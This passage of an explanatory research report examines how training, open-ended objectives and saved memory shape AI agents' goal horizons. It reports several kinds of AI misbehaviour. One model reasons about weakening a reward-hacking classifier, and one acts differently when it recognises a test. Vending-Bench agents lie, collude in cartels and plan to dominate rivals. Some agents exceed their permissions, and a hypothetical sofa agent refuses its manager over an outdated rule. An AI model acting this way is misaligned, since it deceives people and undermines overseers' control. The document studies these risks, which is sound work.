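However, the penalty applies only when the two goals lead to different actions. Usually the best way to get a problem solved eventually is to solve it now, so a model whose goal is a solution at any date earns the same reward as one whose goal is a solution within five minutes. If one training task in a thousand lets the model give up its score for a better chance of a later solution, the other 999 reward both goals equally.

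Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which developers train a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows and it learns to want as many coins as possible over all time. A model with that goal might perform just as well in training, or it might perform slightly worse but keep the goal because training doesn't remove every inefficiency. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, yet some people try to influence a future that distant.

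A commenter on Carlsmith's report objected that the definition of an episode determines which consequences can affect the reward, but not which goals the reward encourages. If developers had good enough tools for examining a model's internals, they could reward it within minutes for signs that it cared about the next century. A long-range goal might also tend to accompany good performance, and then rewarding the performance would strengthen the goal.

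Carlsmith accepts that some cases are like this. For example, "get as many coins as possible" may be a simpler goal than "get as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes", and could leave the model more capacity for finding coins. The basic argument therefore shows what the reward can depend on, but is weaker as a prediction of what models will want.

### Do goals have deadlines by default?

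Many goals have no natural deadline, which is one reason to expect training to produce beyond-episode goals. Carlsmith suggests that "solve the problem I've been given" is an easy goal for a model to learn, and that making the model indifferent to a solution that comes after five minutes might take extra work. Developers may not know how to do this, or may not want to.

A goal can also be limited to the episode without mentioning time. For instance, a model might care about giving honest answers but not about anything those answers lead to. Its goal is then complete as soon as it has answered.

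A model may also learn to measure its deadlines in clicks or simulated steps instead of days. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal is limited to the episode only if it has some bound in calendar time.

Some researchers also expect capable models to reflect on their jumble of impulses and settle on a clearer goal, such as getting the most coins over all time. Carlsmith doubts that reflection usually leads to such long-term goals, since reflective people often choose short-term ones. He worries that alignment researchers who care about the very long run may assume that any rational mind would too.

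Developers can also train against long-range goals by offering the model a choice between a few coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it for waiting. Carlsmith thinks this works best before the model understands it is in training, because after that its choices are less reliable evidence of what it wants.

### Would longer episodes make a difference?

Changing an AI agent's goal from "this week" to "for ever" would be a small edit if one component stored the goal and another worked out how to achieve it. Carlsmith suspects that real models are messier, with goals, habits, beliefs and patterns of attention mixed together, as they are in people. He gives the example of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. Probably no tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him care most about the distant future, because too much else about him would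 have to change.

Training on month-long episodes could cause some of those other changes in a model. Carlsmith thinks this raises the chance of a beyond-episode goal "at least somewhat", but he acknowledges that each step has little support.

| Step | How it would work | Carlsmith's description |
|---|---|---|
| Habits | The model gets used to reasoning about long-run consequences and better at predicting them, which makes a longer-range goal easier to form | The most concrete reason he can give for an intuition |
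| Attention | The model thinks more about what happens after the episode, and its goals attach to those things | Especially speculative |
| Losing the limit | A model that already cares about the next month extends its concern to the indefinite future more readily than one that cares about five minutes | A very hazy intuition that he doesn't know how to justify |

He considers using simplicity to support the last step, but "five minutes" doesn't seem much simpler than "a month", so simplicity wouldn't push one kind of model towards an unlimited goal more than the other.

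The penalty for long-range goals may provide better support. Suppose an agent can make four investments that each reduce its reward slightly now and bring a benefit after an hour, a day, a week and a year, respectively. An agent that cares about the indefinite future makes all four. It loses reward on all of them if episodes last five minutes, but only on the last if episodes last a month, so longer episodes give training fewer chances to discourage its goal. This argument doesn't apply if developers train the agent in a simulated workplace that they delete after each attempt, because then no investment can bring a benefit after the episode ends.

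The first step in the table may not depend on long episodes. KLong, the model that learned to reproduce research papers, became much more persistent by imitating another model's long attempts. If habits of long-range thinking make beyond-episode goals more likely, developers might create those habits through imitation too.

### What if developers reward expected long-term results?

Developers can also keep episodes short and reward a model for the long-term results they expect from its behaviour. For example, the complaints agent from the subscription business has week-long episodes, but its reward includes a forecast of how many customers will cancel over the following year.

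Here the developers are trying to create a beyond-episode goal. If they succeed, the agent cares about keeping customers next year, although nothing that happens next year can affect its reward. If they fail, it may care only about the forecast due by the end of the week. Carlsmith describes the method as a kind of deliberate goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization, which developers normally try to avoid, happens when a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one the reward specifies.

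Carlsmith thinks the habits that long episodes might build could develop here too, and if the forecasts cover ten years, so might the goal.

Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that forecasts make it harder to control which long-term goal the model learns. Suppose the complaints agent can either solve customers' problems or make the cancellation page hard to find, and the forecast predicts 60 cancellations either way, down from 100. Training then equally rewards wanting to help customers and wanting to trap them. A year of real results might distinguish the two, as trapped customers complained to regulators or warned their friends. He gives honesty as a possible example. Developers might be relying on the model to pursue its long-term goal honestly, but be unable to tell whether it had learned to do so.

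This method carries the more direct risk for the argument about demand, because customers' objectives can cover years and developers can't run many year-long episodes. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI for aims such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year, but says this doesn't imply a strong incentive to build AI that optimises distant galaxies in the year five trillion. If commercial training produced goals of that kind, it would probably be by accident.

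### Harmlessness also concerns the distant future

Safety training can also push models towards caring about distant consequences, a point Carlsmith credits to Daniel Kokotajlo. When a company trains a chatbot to be harmless, each episode may be a single short conversation, but the company wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People would also object if an AI system finished a short job in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later.

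Harmlessness training doesn't necessarily produce a long-range goal. A model could refuse to write bomb instructions because it has learned not to write them, without caring about the eventual victims, much as it could value an honest answer without caring what the answer leads to. A model that did care about the victims would also refuse, so rewarding the refusal doesn't determine which motive the model learns.

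Concern for the distant future can also be fairly safe. A model can refuse to help poison the water by doing nothing, whereas one that wants to make sure nobody ever poisons it has a reason to guard it indefinitely and might want power to do so. A fall in the share of purely myopic models could therefore be partly intentional, and some of the long-range concerns that replaced myopia could make models safer.

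### Which reward would a reward-seeker want?

The same question arises for reward-seekers. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward for the current episode only, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker wants it for a larger group, such as all copies of the same model, including those that run later. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that which kind training produces may depend partly on what a model thinks it is before reinforcement learning begins.

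The text models first learn from usually describes an AI system as one thing with one name, rather than as many separate conversations. Companies may then train a model to have a consistent character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, is meant to give the model a stable sense of identity. If a model takes "I" to mean every copy, it may take "my reward" to include the reward those copies get in other episodes.

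The post gives one transcript as weak evidence. Researchers asked a model to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, and the model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier. Nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode, so the model seemed to be protecting reward outside it. But the researchers had built this model to exploit faults in scoring, so it may not be typical.

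Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from caring about reward after the episode when episodes affect one another. In one training method, a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly explaining what it did. Suppose it cheated on the task. Admitting this earns 1 point, but lets the developers fix a fault that would have brought later copies 5 points. An on-episode reward-seeker would confess to earn the point, whereas a beyond-episode reward-seeker would stay silent to protect the 5 points. The silent model earns no reward, so training weakens its concern for later reward.

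Agents that share a software project face a similar choice. If developers score each agent only on its own part, an agent that stops to help another loses reward. The post says that current training on automatically checked tasks involves little interaction of this kind between episodes, so a goal that extends beyond the episode may survive. It predicts more interaction as developers train models to work together.

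Demand for long projects could therefore discourage the wider aim, because developers often divide such projects among many agents. The effect depends on how they assign reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, even if they come from separate transcripts. If a developer trained a team of 64 agents and gave them all one score for the finished project, the team's work would be a single episode and agents would be rewarded for helping each other. If the developer scored each agent separately, training would favour agents that concentrated on their own part.

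Among reward-seekers in the near future, the LessWrong post tentatively expects 55% to be on-episode and 45% beyond-episode, with the 45% made up of 20% that act freely on the wider aim and 25% that hold back in training to keep it. The post leans towards the on-episode kind because, in its view, models' sense of self is easy to change, episodes will interact to some extent, and near-future models won't be very good at protecting their aims from training. It also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that the model partly identifies with the single conversation.

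These figures apply only to reward-seekers. If a fifth of all models were reward-seekers, the estimate would imply that 9% of all models were reward-seekers that care about what happens after the episode. The estimate also rests on reasons that have little to do with episode length, so it is weak evidence that longer tasks will make such models more common.

The two kinds may not stay separate either. Both want reward and differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change in how a model thinks of itself could turn one into the other. The post suggests that notes passed between runs could cause such a change after training.

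### Longer goals or unlimited ones?

Longer episodes could extend a model's goals in two ways. The model might still care only about what happens before the episode ends, so that a model with week-long episodes cares about the week. Or it might come to care about outcomes at any date. Training directly encourages the first, because reward now depends on a longer period. The second needs an additional cause, such as the habits or lack of deadlines that Carlsmith describes.

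According to Carlsmith, a reward-seeker with month-long episodes has a reason to help take over the scoring system only if the attempt will bring it reward within a month. A model with an indefinite goal might also join an attempt that would take years.

They also have different effects on the share of myopic goals. Suppose 100 models have one-hour episodes, and developers move 40 of them to week-long episodes to meet demand for longer work. In the last row of the table, 12 of those 40 come to care about the indefinite future.

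| Situation | Goals that end within a day | Goals that end within a month | Goals with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 models have one-hour episodes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 have week-long episodes and their goals stretch to a week | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 have week-long episodes and 12 of them get indefinite goals | 60 | 88 | 12 |

If "myopic" means caring about no more than a day, the share of myopic models falls to 60% whether goals only stretch or some become indefinite. With a limit of a month, the share stays at 100% if goals only stretch and falls to 88% if some become indefinite. Stretching alone could therefore make myopic goals rarer under the one-day definition, even though no model would care about next year. If Rohin Shah is right that training episodes will last a week or a month at most, stretched goals would generally have the same limit in training.

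That limit may not hold once customers are using the model. Redwood Research asks how long a reward-seeker will think its episode is when it has access to dangerous capabilities. A model trained on week-long episodes might treat a six-month assignment as one long episode and care about reward at the end of it. Its goal would still have an end date, but it would have much more time to gain power. Redwood Research considers a takeover attempt much more plausible in such a case.

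A longer episode doesn't guarantee a broader goal. Redwood Research describes models that care only about the credit for their current action. If developers give one undiscounted score at the end of the episode, every action gets the same credit, so these models behave just like models that care about the whole episode and earn the same reward.

### The missing experiment

In 2023 Carlsmith proposed training models on episodes of different lengths and testing how far ahead they cared. He thought researchers could adapt existing experiments on goal misgeneralization, using models that have some sense of time but don't yet understand that they are in training.

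For instance, researchers could train one group of models on one-day episodes and another on week-long ones, then offer each model 5 coins now or 10 coins later. If training only extends a model's goals to the length of its episodes, the first group should refuse to wait more than a day and the second more than a week. If longer episodes also make models more likely to develop goals with no time limit, more models in the second group than in the first should be willing to wait a year.

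The closest published work varies the length of training but measures behaviour or skill rather than goals. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a small simulated world in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole and loses a hundredth of a point for each step it takes. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can score with two blocks instead of one. Agents that took more future steps into account were more likely to learn this trick, and a fully short-sighted agent did not learn it. In the main version, the researchers calculated each agent's behaviour directly from the reward and horizon they had chosen, so an agent could not develop a goal that extended beyond its training.

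The length of training examples can also affect how long an agent keeps working. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small language model to imitate recordings of another model working at a command line. They cut the recordings off at different lengths, from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Models trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop too early.

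Going from about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens barely changed the number of successful attempts (111 and 110), but lengthened the average successful attempt from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds of interaction. Dang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of excessive persistence. The result fits the idea that long training builds lasting habits, but an agent can persist too long without caring about what happens after the episode.

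In other studies, researchers tell the agent what to achieve. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that some agents trained to reach nearby targets can also reach more distant ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that training on increasingly distant targets can make agents worse at reaching nearby ones. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated buying desk that includes customer retention and supplier reliability. An agent could become very good at any of these tasks without caring about anything that happens after the last step.

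*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues that came closer to studying a preference about time. Their agents collect coins in small grid worlds and can press buttons that delay shutdown. The researchers rewarded the agents for being neutral between longer and shorter runs, and the agents became almost perfectly neutral while still collecting coins well. Researchers can evidently train and measure an attitude to the length of a run, at least in a toy world. But they rewarded neutrality directly here, whereas Carlsmith's experiment would show which attitudes develop when developers reward only the task.

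## What do tests show about models' time preferences and open-ended objectives?

Language models choosing between money soon and more money later answer more patiently than people, but their answers change with the wording of the prompt. Open-ended objectives have clearer effects on what models do. In one study, adding a long-term goal to a model's instructions sharply raised covert misconduct. Given the same instruction to run a simulated business for profit, some models lied and others stayed honest. None of these tests shows a model keeping such an objective after the instruction is removed.

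### How patient are language models?

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that economists use to measure people's patience. The study gave 12 language models eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment started at 20 cents and fell by a cent with each question, to 13 cents. Each model replied with the number of the first question at which it would rather wait.

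That number implies a discount factor for the three weeks between the payments. For example, a model that first waits at question 3 prefers 19 cents sooner to 20 cents later, but 20 cents later to 18 cents sooner. It therefore values a payment three weeks later at between 90% and 95% of the same payment made sooner.

The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and compared their average discount factors under the two instructions. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Some others, including GPT-4o, misinterpreted the instruction and tended to be impatient even when told to look ahead. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered. The two responsive models also became more patient when they played a finance minister and less patient in an imagined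 disaster.

Mazyaki and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices. A DeepSeek model chose question 7, then question 5 when given the same choices again, and explained that it had estimated where a typical person would switch. Alibaba's Qwen3 moved from 5 to 4 and gave a similar explanation. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong, but these explanations fit the answers, which varied as guesses about other people might.

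The test also can't identify very far-sighted models. Starting to wait at question 2 shows only that a model's three-week discount factor is above 0.95. A factor just above 0.95 shrinks the value of money a year away to about 41%, while a factor of 1 doesn't shrink it at all. An agent that cared equally about every year of the next century would therefore give the same answer as one whose concern more than halved within a year.

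Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a longer questionnaire of 27 choices. Psychologists often describe people's answers with a formula in which $100 after *D* days is worth 100 / (1 + *kD*) dollars today, so a lower discount rate, *k*, means more patience. People had a *k* of about 0.013, and the models' rates were between an eighth and a third of that. $100 a year away is therefore worth about $17 today at the human rate, compared with $39 to $63 at the models' rates.

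However, the models' patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

In another test, the researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model that was the study's main focus, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared in the list. Leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases, though the smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines. Strong models can evidently follow a time limit that someone else sets, whatever their own preference.

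### Do these choices reveal a goal?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, especially a component in layer 24 that moves information between words.

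They could also change the preference by adding a particular pattern to the activity in layer 22, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. That would raise a 50% share of long-term answers to 77%. The same change shifted the model's free writing from handling urgent problems towards strategy, but a slightly stronger change made the writing worse.

One internal change affected both the payment choices and the writing, which is the best evidence that the choices reflect something more general than a habit of picking certain numbers. But it could be a general style of answering that the model adopts temporarily, as an actor plays a patient character only during a performance. The researchers also found that the same part of the network carried information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so it doesn't represent only time preference.

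Part of the problem is that the payments are hypothetical, so a model gives up nothing by choosing to wait. A better test would look at what an agent does when nobody mentions time. For example, researchers could give an agent a job with an hour to spare and see whether it spends that hour improving its score or writing notes that could help only with later jobs. If models that answer patiently also wrote more of those notes, the questionnaire would be an easy way to estimate how far ahead a model's goals extend. Neither study tested this, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents to future work.

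### Instructed goals and held goals

An agent can pursue an objective because its instructions ask for it, or because training has given the model that goal regardless of its instructions. "Maximise profit" is open-ended in either case, but only a goal from training would persist after the instructions changed.

Suppose a bookseller tells an agent to maximise profit, then writes that the shop is closing and the agent should return the unsold stock. An agent that pursued profit only because it was told to would return the books, but one that held profit as its own goal would have a reason to delay or to keep back the titles that were selling well.

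In an intermediate case, an agent might drop the profit goal at once but then lie to the publishers to get better refunds. This agent has no lasting goal about books or money, but it tends to press hard for whatever it has been asked to do, and that tendency would remain if its objective changed.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding a long-term goal to an agent's instructions affects its behavior. In each of 400 scenarios, the agent had a short, harmless task, and another language model judged whether it secretly pursued something else. With no added goal or pressure, the judge found covert misconduct in 22% to 32% of tests. Adding only the goal raised the rate to 74% for OpenAI's o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79% for Qwen3-32B and 81% for Qwen3-8B. All four models were at least a year and a half old by late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

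The true effect is probably smaller than these figures. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model misbehaved when given the long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, which favours scenarios where the goal leads to misbehaviour. Human reviewers also agreed with only about 83% of the judge's findings of misconduct in the sample they checked.

The long-term goals were also about gaining or keeping power, such as by avoiding replacement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a goal's time horizon from that of its content. A goal of keeping a product catalogue accurate for ten years might have caused far less misconduct, and a goal of gaining power within the next hour might have caused just as much.

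### A vending machine run for profit

*Vending-Bench 2* tests AI agents on an open-ended commercial objective in a simulated business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on running businesses, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and tells it to maximise its bank balance over one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the simulation ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

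"Maximise profit" sets no upper limit, but only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so the objective doesn't make the agent care about next year. An agent that followed the instruction exactly would let its stock run down in the last weeks, even though a real owner would want a full machine.

Early agents often lost track of this kind of work. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had some runs that derailed in the original version of the simulation. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops about side issues, and they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory did not seem to be the cause. The best models now work at a steady rate all year, helped by note-taking and reminder tools that Andon Labs has since added.

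The table shows results from September 2026, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct occurred in the Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
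| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged the reduced amounts.

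The most profitable model was also the honest one, so an agent can do well at the objective without deceiving anyone. An open-ended instruction gives every model the same reason to misbehave, and training seems to determine what kinds of misconduct each will engage in. Opus 5 joined cartels whenever it played against other agents. Its successor refused every time, though it earned 17% less than Opus 5 in the solo simulation.

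A one-year deadline also gives an agent plenty of time to benefit from gaining power. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan is a small example of instrumental convergence, since controlling a rival helps an agent make money within the year. The slightly earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics, so this behaviour has not consistently increased or decreased with each release.

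Some models now recognise the simulation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper about the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was part of the test. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Recognising a test can also change whether a model breaks rules. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reported that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one tempting task, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same addition to the prompt lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

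It's hard to tell which way this biases the vending results. A model that suspects it's being tested might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the suppliers aren't real.

Tests with real businesses avoid some of this uncertainty. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents invent and run companies with real customers. One company, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

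Here an open-ended objective produced very little activity. A new business can rarely earn back its costs in 77 hours, so spending almost nothing was a good way to rank highly. With a year to recover the money, the same instruction could have justified far more advertising. An agent's deadline heavily affects how much it does when its goal is "as much as possible."

### Can a bounded goal justify unlimited effort?

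Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might keep acquiring resources even if customers gave it a fixed target instead of an open-ended instruction. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9% sure, a recount that makes it 99.99% sure has some value, and nothing in the goal counts against recounting. The next check is worth a tenth as much, which is still more than nothing. The AI could go on acquiring computers and measuring equipment for ever smaller gains in certainty.

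The argument depends on the agent not caring how much effort it uses. Suppose it does care, and a recount is worth the effort only if it adds more than 0.02 percentage points of certainty. The first recount adds 0.09 points, so the agent does it. The second would add only 0.009, so the agent stops.

Real agents cost money to run. Andon Labs paid $810 in fees for each simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. A customer who wanted only a million paperclips would not pay for an agent to keep recounting them forever. Customers therefore have good reason to limit runs, and a scaffold can end one after a set time or number of tokens.

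An agent that wants certainty above all would treat a spending limit in the software as an obstacle and might look for computing capacity elsewhere, which an agent that cares about expense has no reason to do. Developers could also build the stopping point into the goal, for example by asking the agent to be 95% sure and no more. Bostrom objected that an enormous plan would also pass the 95% mark, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer a modest one. This is less of a worry with language models than with the abstract reasoner he had in mind, because language models have learned from human writing how people normally do a job.

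Real models can exceed their permissions even when given finite tasks. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which an agent faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's result supports Bostrom's general concern, because a definite task did not keep the agent within bounds. Astra's result suggests that a more capable model can still learn to accept failure, at least on a test its own developer designed.

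### Does the effect end with the instruction?

A model's parameters stay the same while a customer uses it, so an old objective has no effect on a new run with a new instruction and no saved notes. SchemeArena is consistent with this, since the same models misbehaved much less often in test versions without the long-term goal. However, those agents had never received the goal, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when someone removes one.

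Andon Labs could test that with a small change to its simulation. On day 180, the owner would write to the agent that the machine has been sold and tell it to cancel its orders and hand over the money. If the agent kept buying stock or hid some of the balance, it would have continued to pursue its objective within that run after being told to stop.

Saved notes could carry an objective into later runs. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A later run instructed only to keep the accounts tidy might still follow that policy. This wouldn't require any change to the model, though whether an agent's goals drift this way over long periods is a separate question.

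Further training is the other route. If developers reward a model for profit in one task, test scores in another and sales in a third, pushing hard for whatever the prompt asks earns reward every time, while no single objective does. The model could then learn to do this without adopting any of those objectives itself, which would help explain why different models behave so differently with the same vending machine.

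Demand for open-ended work can therefore reduce the share of working time that agents spend on bounded objectives well before it changes any goal a model holds for itself. If a furniture shop asks its agent to sell 200 sofas by the end of June and then stop, the agent has a bounded objective, even if the same model spent the previous month maximising someone else's profit.

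## What do long runs and saved memory do to an agent's goals?

Saved notes can preserve an agent's goal for months, even if each run lasts only minutes and nobody retrains the model. In experiments, recent models mostly keep an assigned goal during a single run, but many keep straying from it if they take over from an agent that had already strayed. Longer runs also make models' mistakes more random, which makes a long plan harder to carry out unless something keeps bringing the agent back to it.

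### How could notes lengthen a goal horizon?

An agent's goals in a given run depend on the model and on the text it receives at the start. In an always-on product, that text includes notes from earlier runs. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that works for days on one objective and then stops from an agent whose stored state survives the end of a task and influences what it does next. Only the second kind can carry a goal over from a finished task.

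Suppose the furniture shop's agent receives a temporary instruction just before a sale. The table follows five of its runs, each three minutes long.

| Run | What happens | What the notes contain afterwards | What would end the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Thursday | The manager asks the agent to keep at least 40 sofas in stock until the sale ends on Sunday | "Keep 40 sofas in stock until Sunday" | The end date in the note |
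| 2: Saturday | The notes have grown long, so the agent condenses them | "Keep 40 sofas in stock" | An edit that restores the date |
| 3: the next Wednesday | Stock falls to 34, and the agent orders six more | The rule, and "ordered 6 to keep our usual minimum" | Deleting both notes |
| 4: a month later | A supplier announces a winter closure, and the agent orders extra sofas in advance | The rule, both orders and a plan for the winter | Deleting all of these notes |
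| 5: a week after that | The manager asks for space for a new range of beds, and the agent refuses because of the "stock policy" | All of the above, and a record of the refusal | A clear order to drop the rule, or a full reset |

After 15 minutes of work, an aim that the manager meant to last four days now extends through the winter. A model whose only goal is to follow today's instructions and notes could have produced all five runs without caring about the winter. The whole system's goal horizon has grown, but the model's own goals haven't changed. Wiping the notes at any point would therefore end the aim, but the agent would also forget any refunds it had promised, and the extra sofas would still arrive.

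Similar changes happen in real systems. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising gradually distorts what an agent has stored, and how an agent can turn a clumsy workaround into a fixed habit. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), giving agents biased memories changed how every model in the study used its tools. The effect could be close to its maximum even when only a small fraction of the memories were biased.

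### Which aims would spread?

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical model that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. The model usually reacts in a short-sighted way, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant, but occasionally it leaves a note encouraging later copies of itself to improve how AI systems are treated. As those copies read the note and add to it, a passing preference could become a long-term aim, and eventually a reason to take power over the company.

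Long-range goals have an advantage in this process. An agent that wants something to happen next year has a reason to get next month's runs to work toward it, unlike an agent that cares only about today's job.

Whether an aim spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to, on average, before someone deletes it. Starting from ten notes, an average of 1.2 gives about 62 notes in the tenth round, while an average of 0.8 gives about one. Several of the remedies Redwood Research suggests would lower this average, including deleting memory periodically, keeping separate memory stores and running some copies without memory. Testing a model before release may not be enough, because testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated notes.

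When Redwood Research published *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, it called the risk speculative. A commenter on the post argued that selection among written notes should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. By that argument, notes are unlikely to give a model power-seeking values if training hasn't. The argument is weaker if a developer works hard to prevent such values in training but ignores them afterwards.

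Notes can at least preserve a goal that someone has deliberately planted. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to be misaligned. They found that a goal one of these agents saved to memory could still steer later agents after 100 unrelated sessions, though in some cases agents in later sessions rejected it.

Saved notes might also widen the aims of a reward-seeker that initially cares only about the current episode. If its notes describe all runs as one continuing agent with a shared score, it may begin to count later runs' reward as its own. This change makes little difference to what the model does in the current run, so the model has little reason to resist it. Tests before release would have correctly found the model short-sighted, because the change would come after them. Nobody appears to have observed such a change.

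### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal "goal drift". In the first dedicated experiment, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. They assigned the agent one of two goals, maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails in favour of the other goal.

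The drift score measures how much pressure lowers the fraction of its budget that an agent puts into the right shares. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents to ignore everything except the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

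A second test was more like the sofa example. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the temporary phase was over and switch to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

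Agents were generally worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones. So a temporary aim can outlast its purpose when an agent leaves its earlier work in place, even if the agent has stopped adding to that work.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with repeated nonsense, drift increased as the history grew longer. Agents seem to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

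In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They also had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, which resembles a company upgrading its agent and keeping the old one's records.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | The newer models showed almost no drift |
| Taking over after those 30 steps | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift; only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered |
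| Taking over after a 32-step temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps |
| Researchers reverse the goal after 15 steps | Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal; the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switched |

In the third test, most models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they left existing money in the old shares.

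In the last test, Menon and colleagues removed an objective partway through the run, which comes close to what the vending-machine experiments lacked. Two models kept pursuing the old objective. However, the researchers had edited the original instructions without announcing the change, and the transcript still contained 15 steps of profit-seeking. They couldn't tell whether the models had missed the change or decided to ignore it. Either way, the old goal came from the transcript, so it would have ended with that run.

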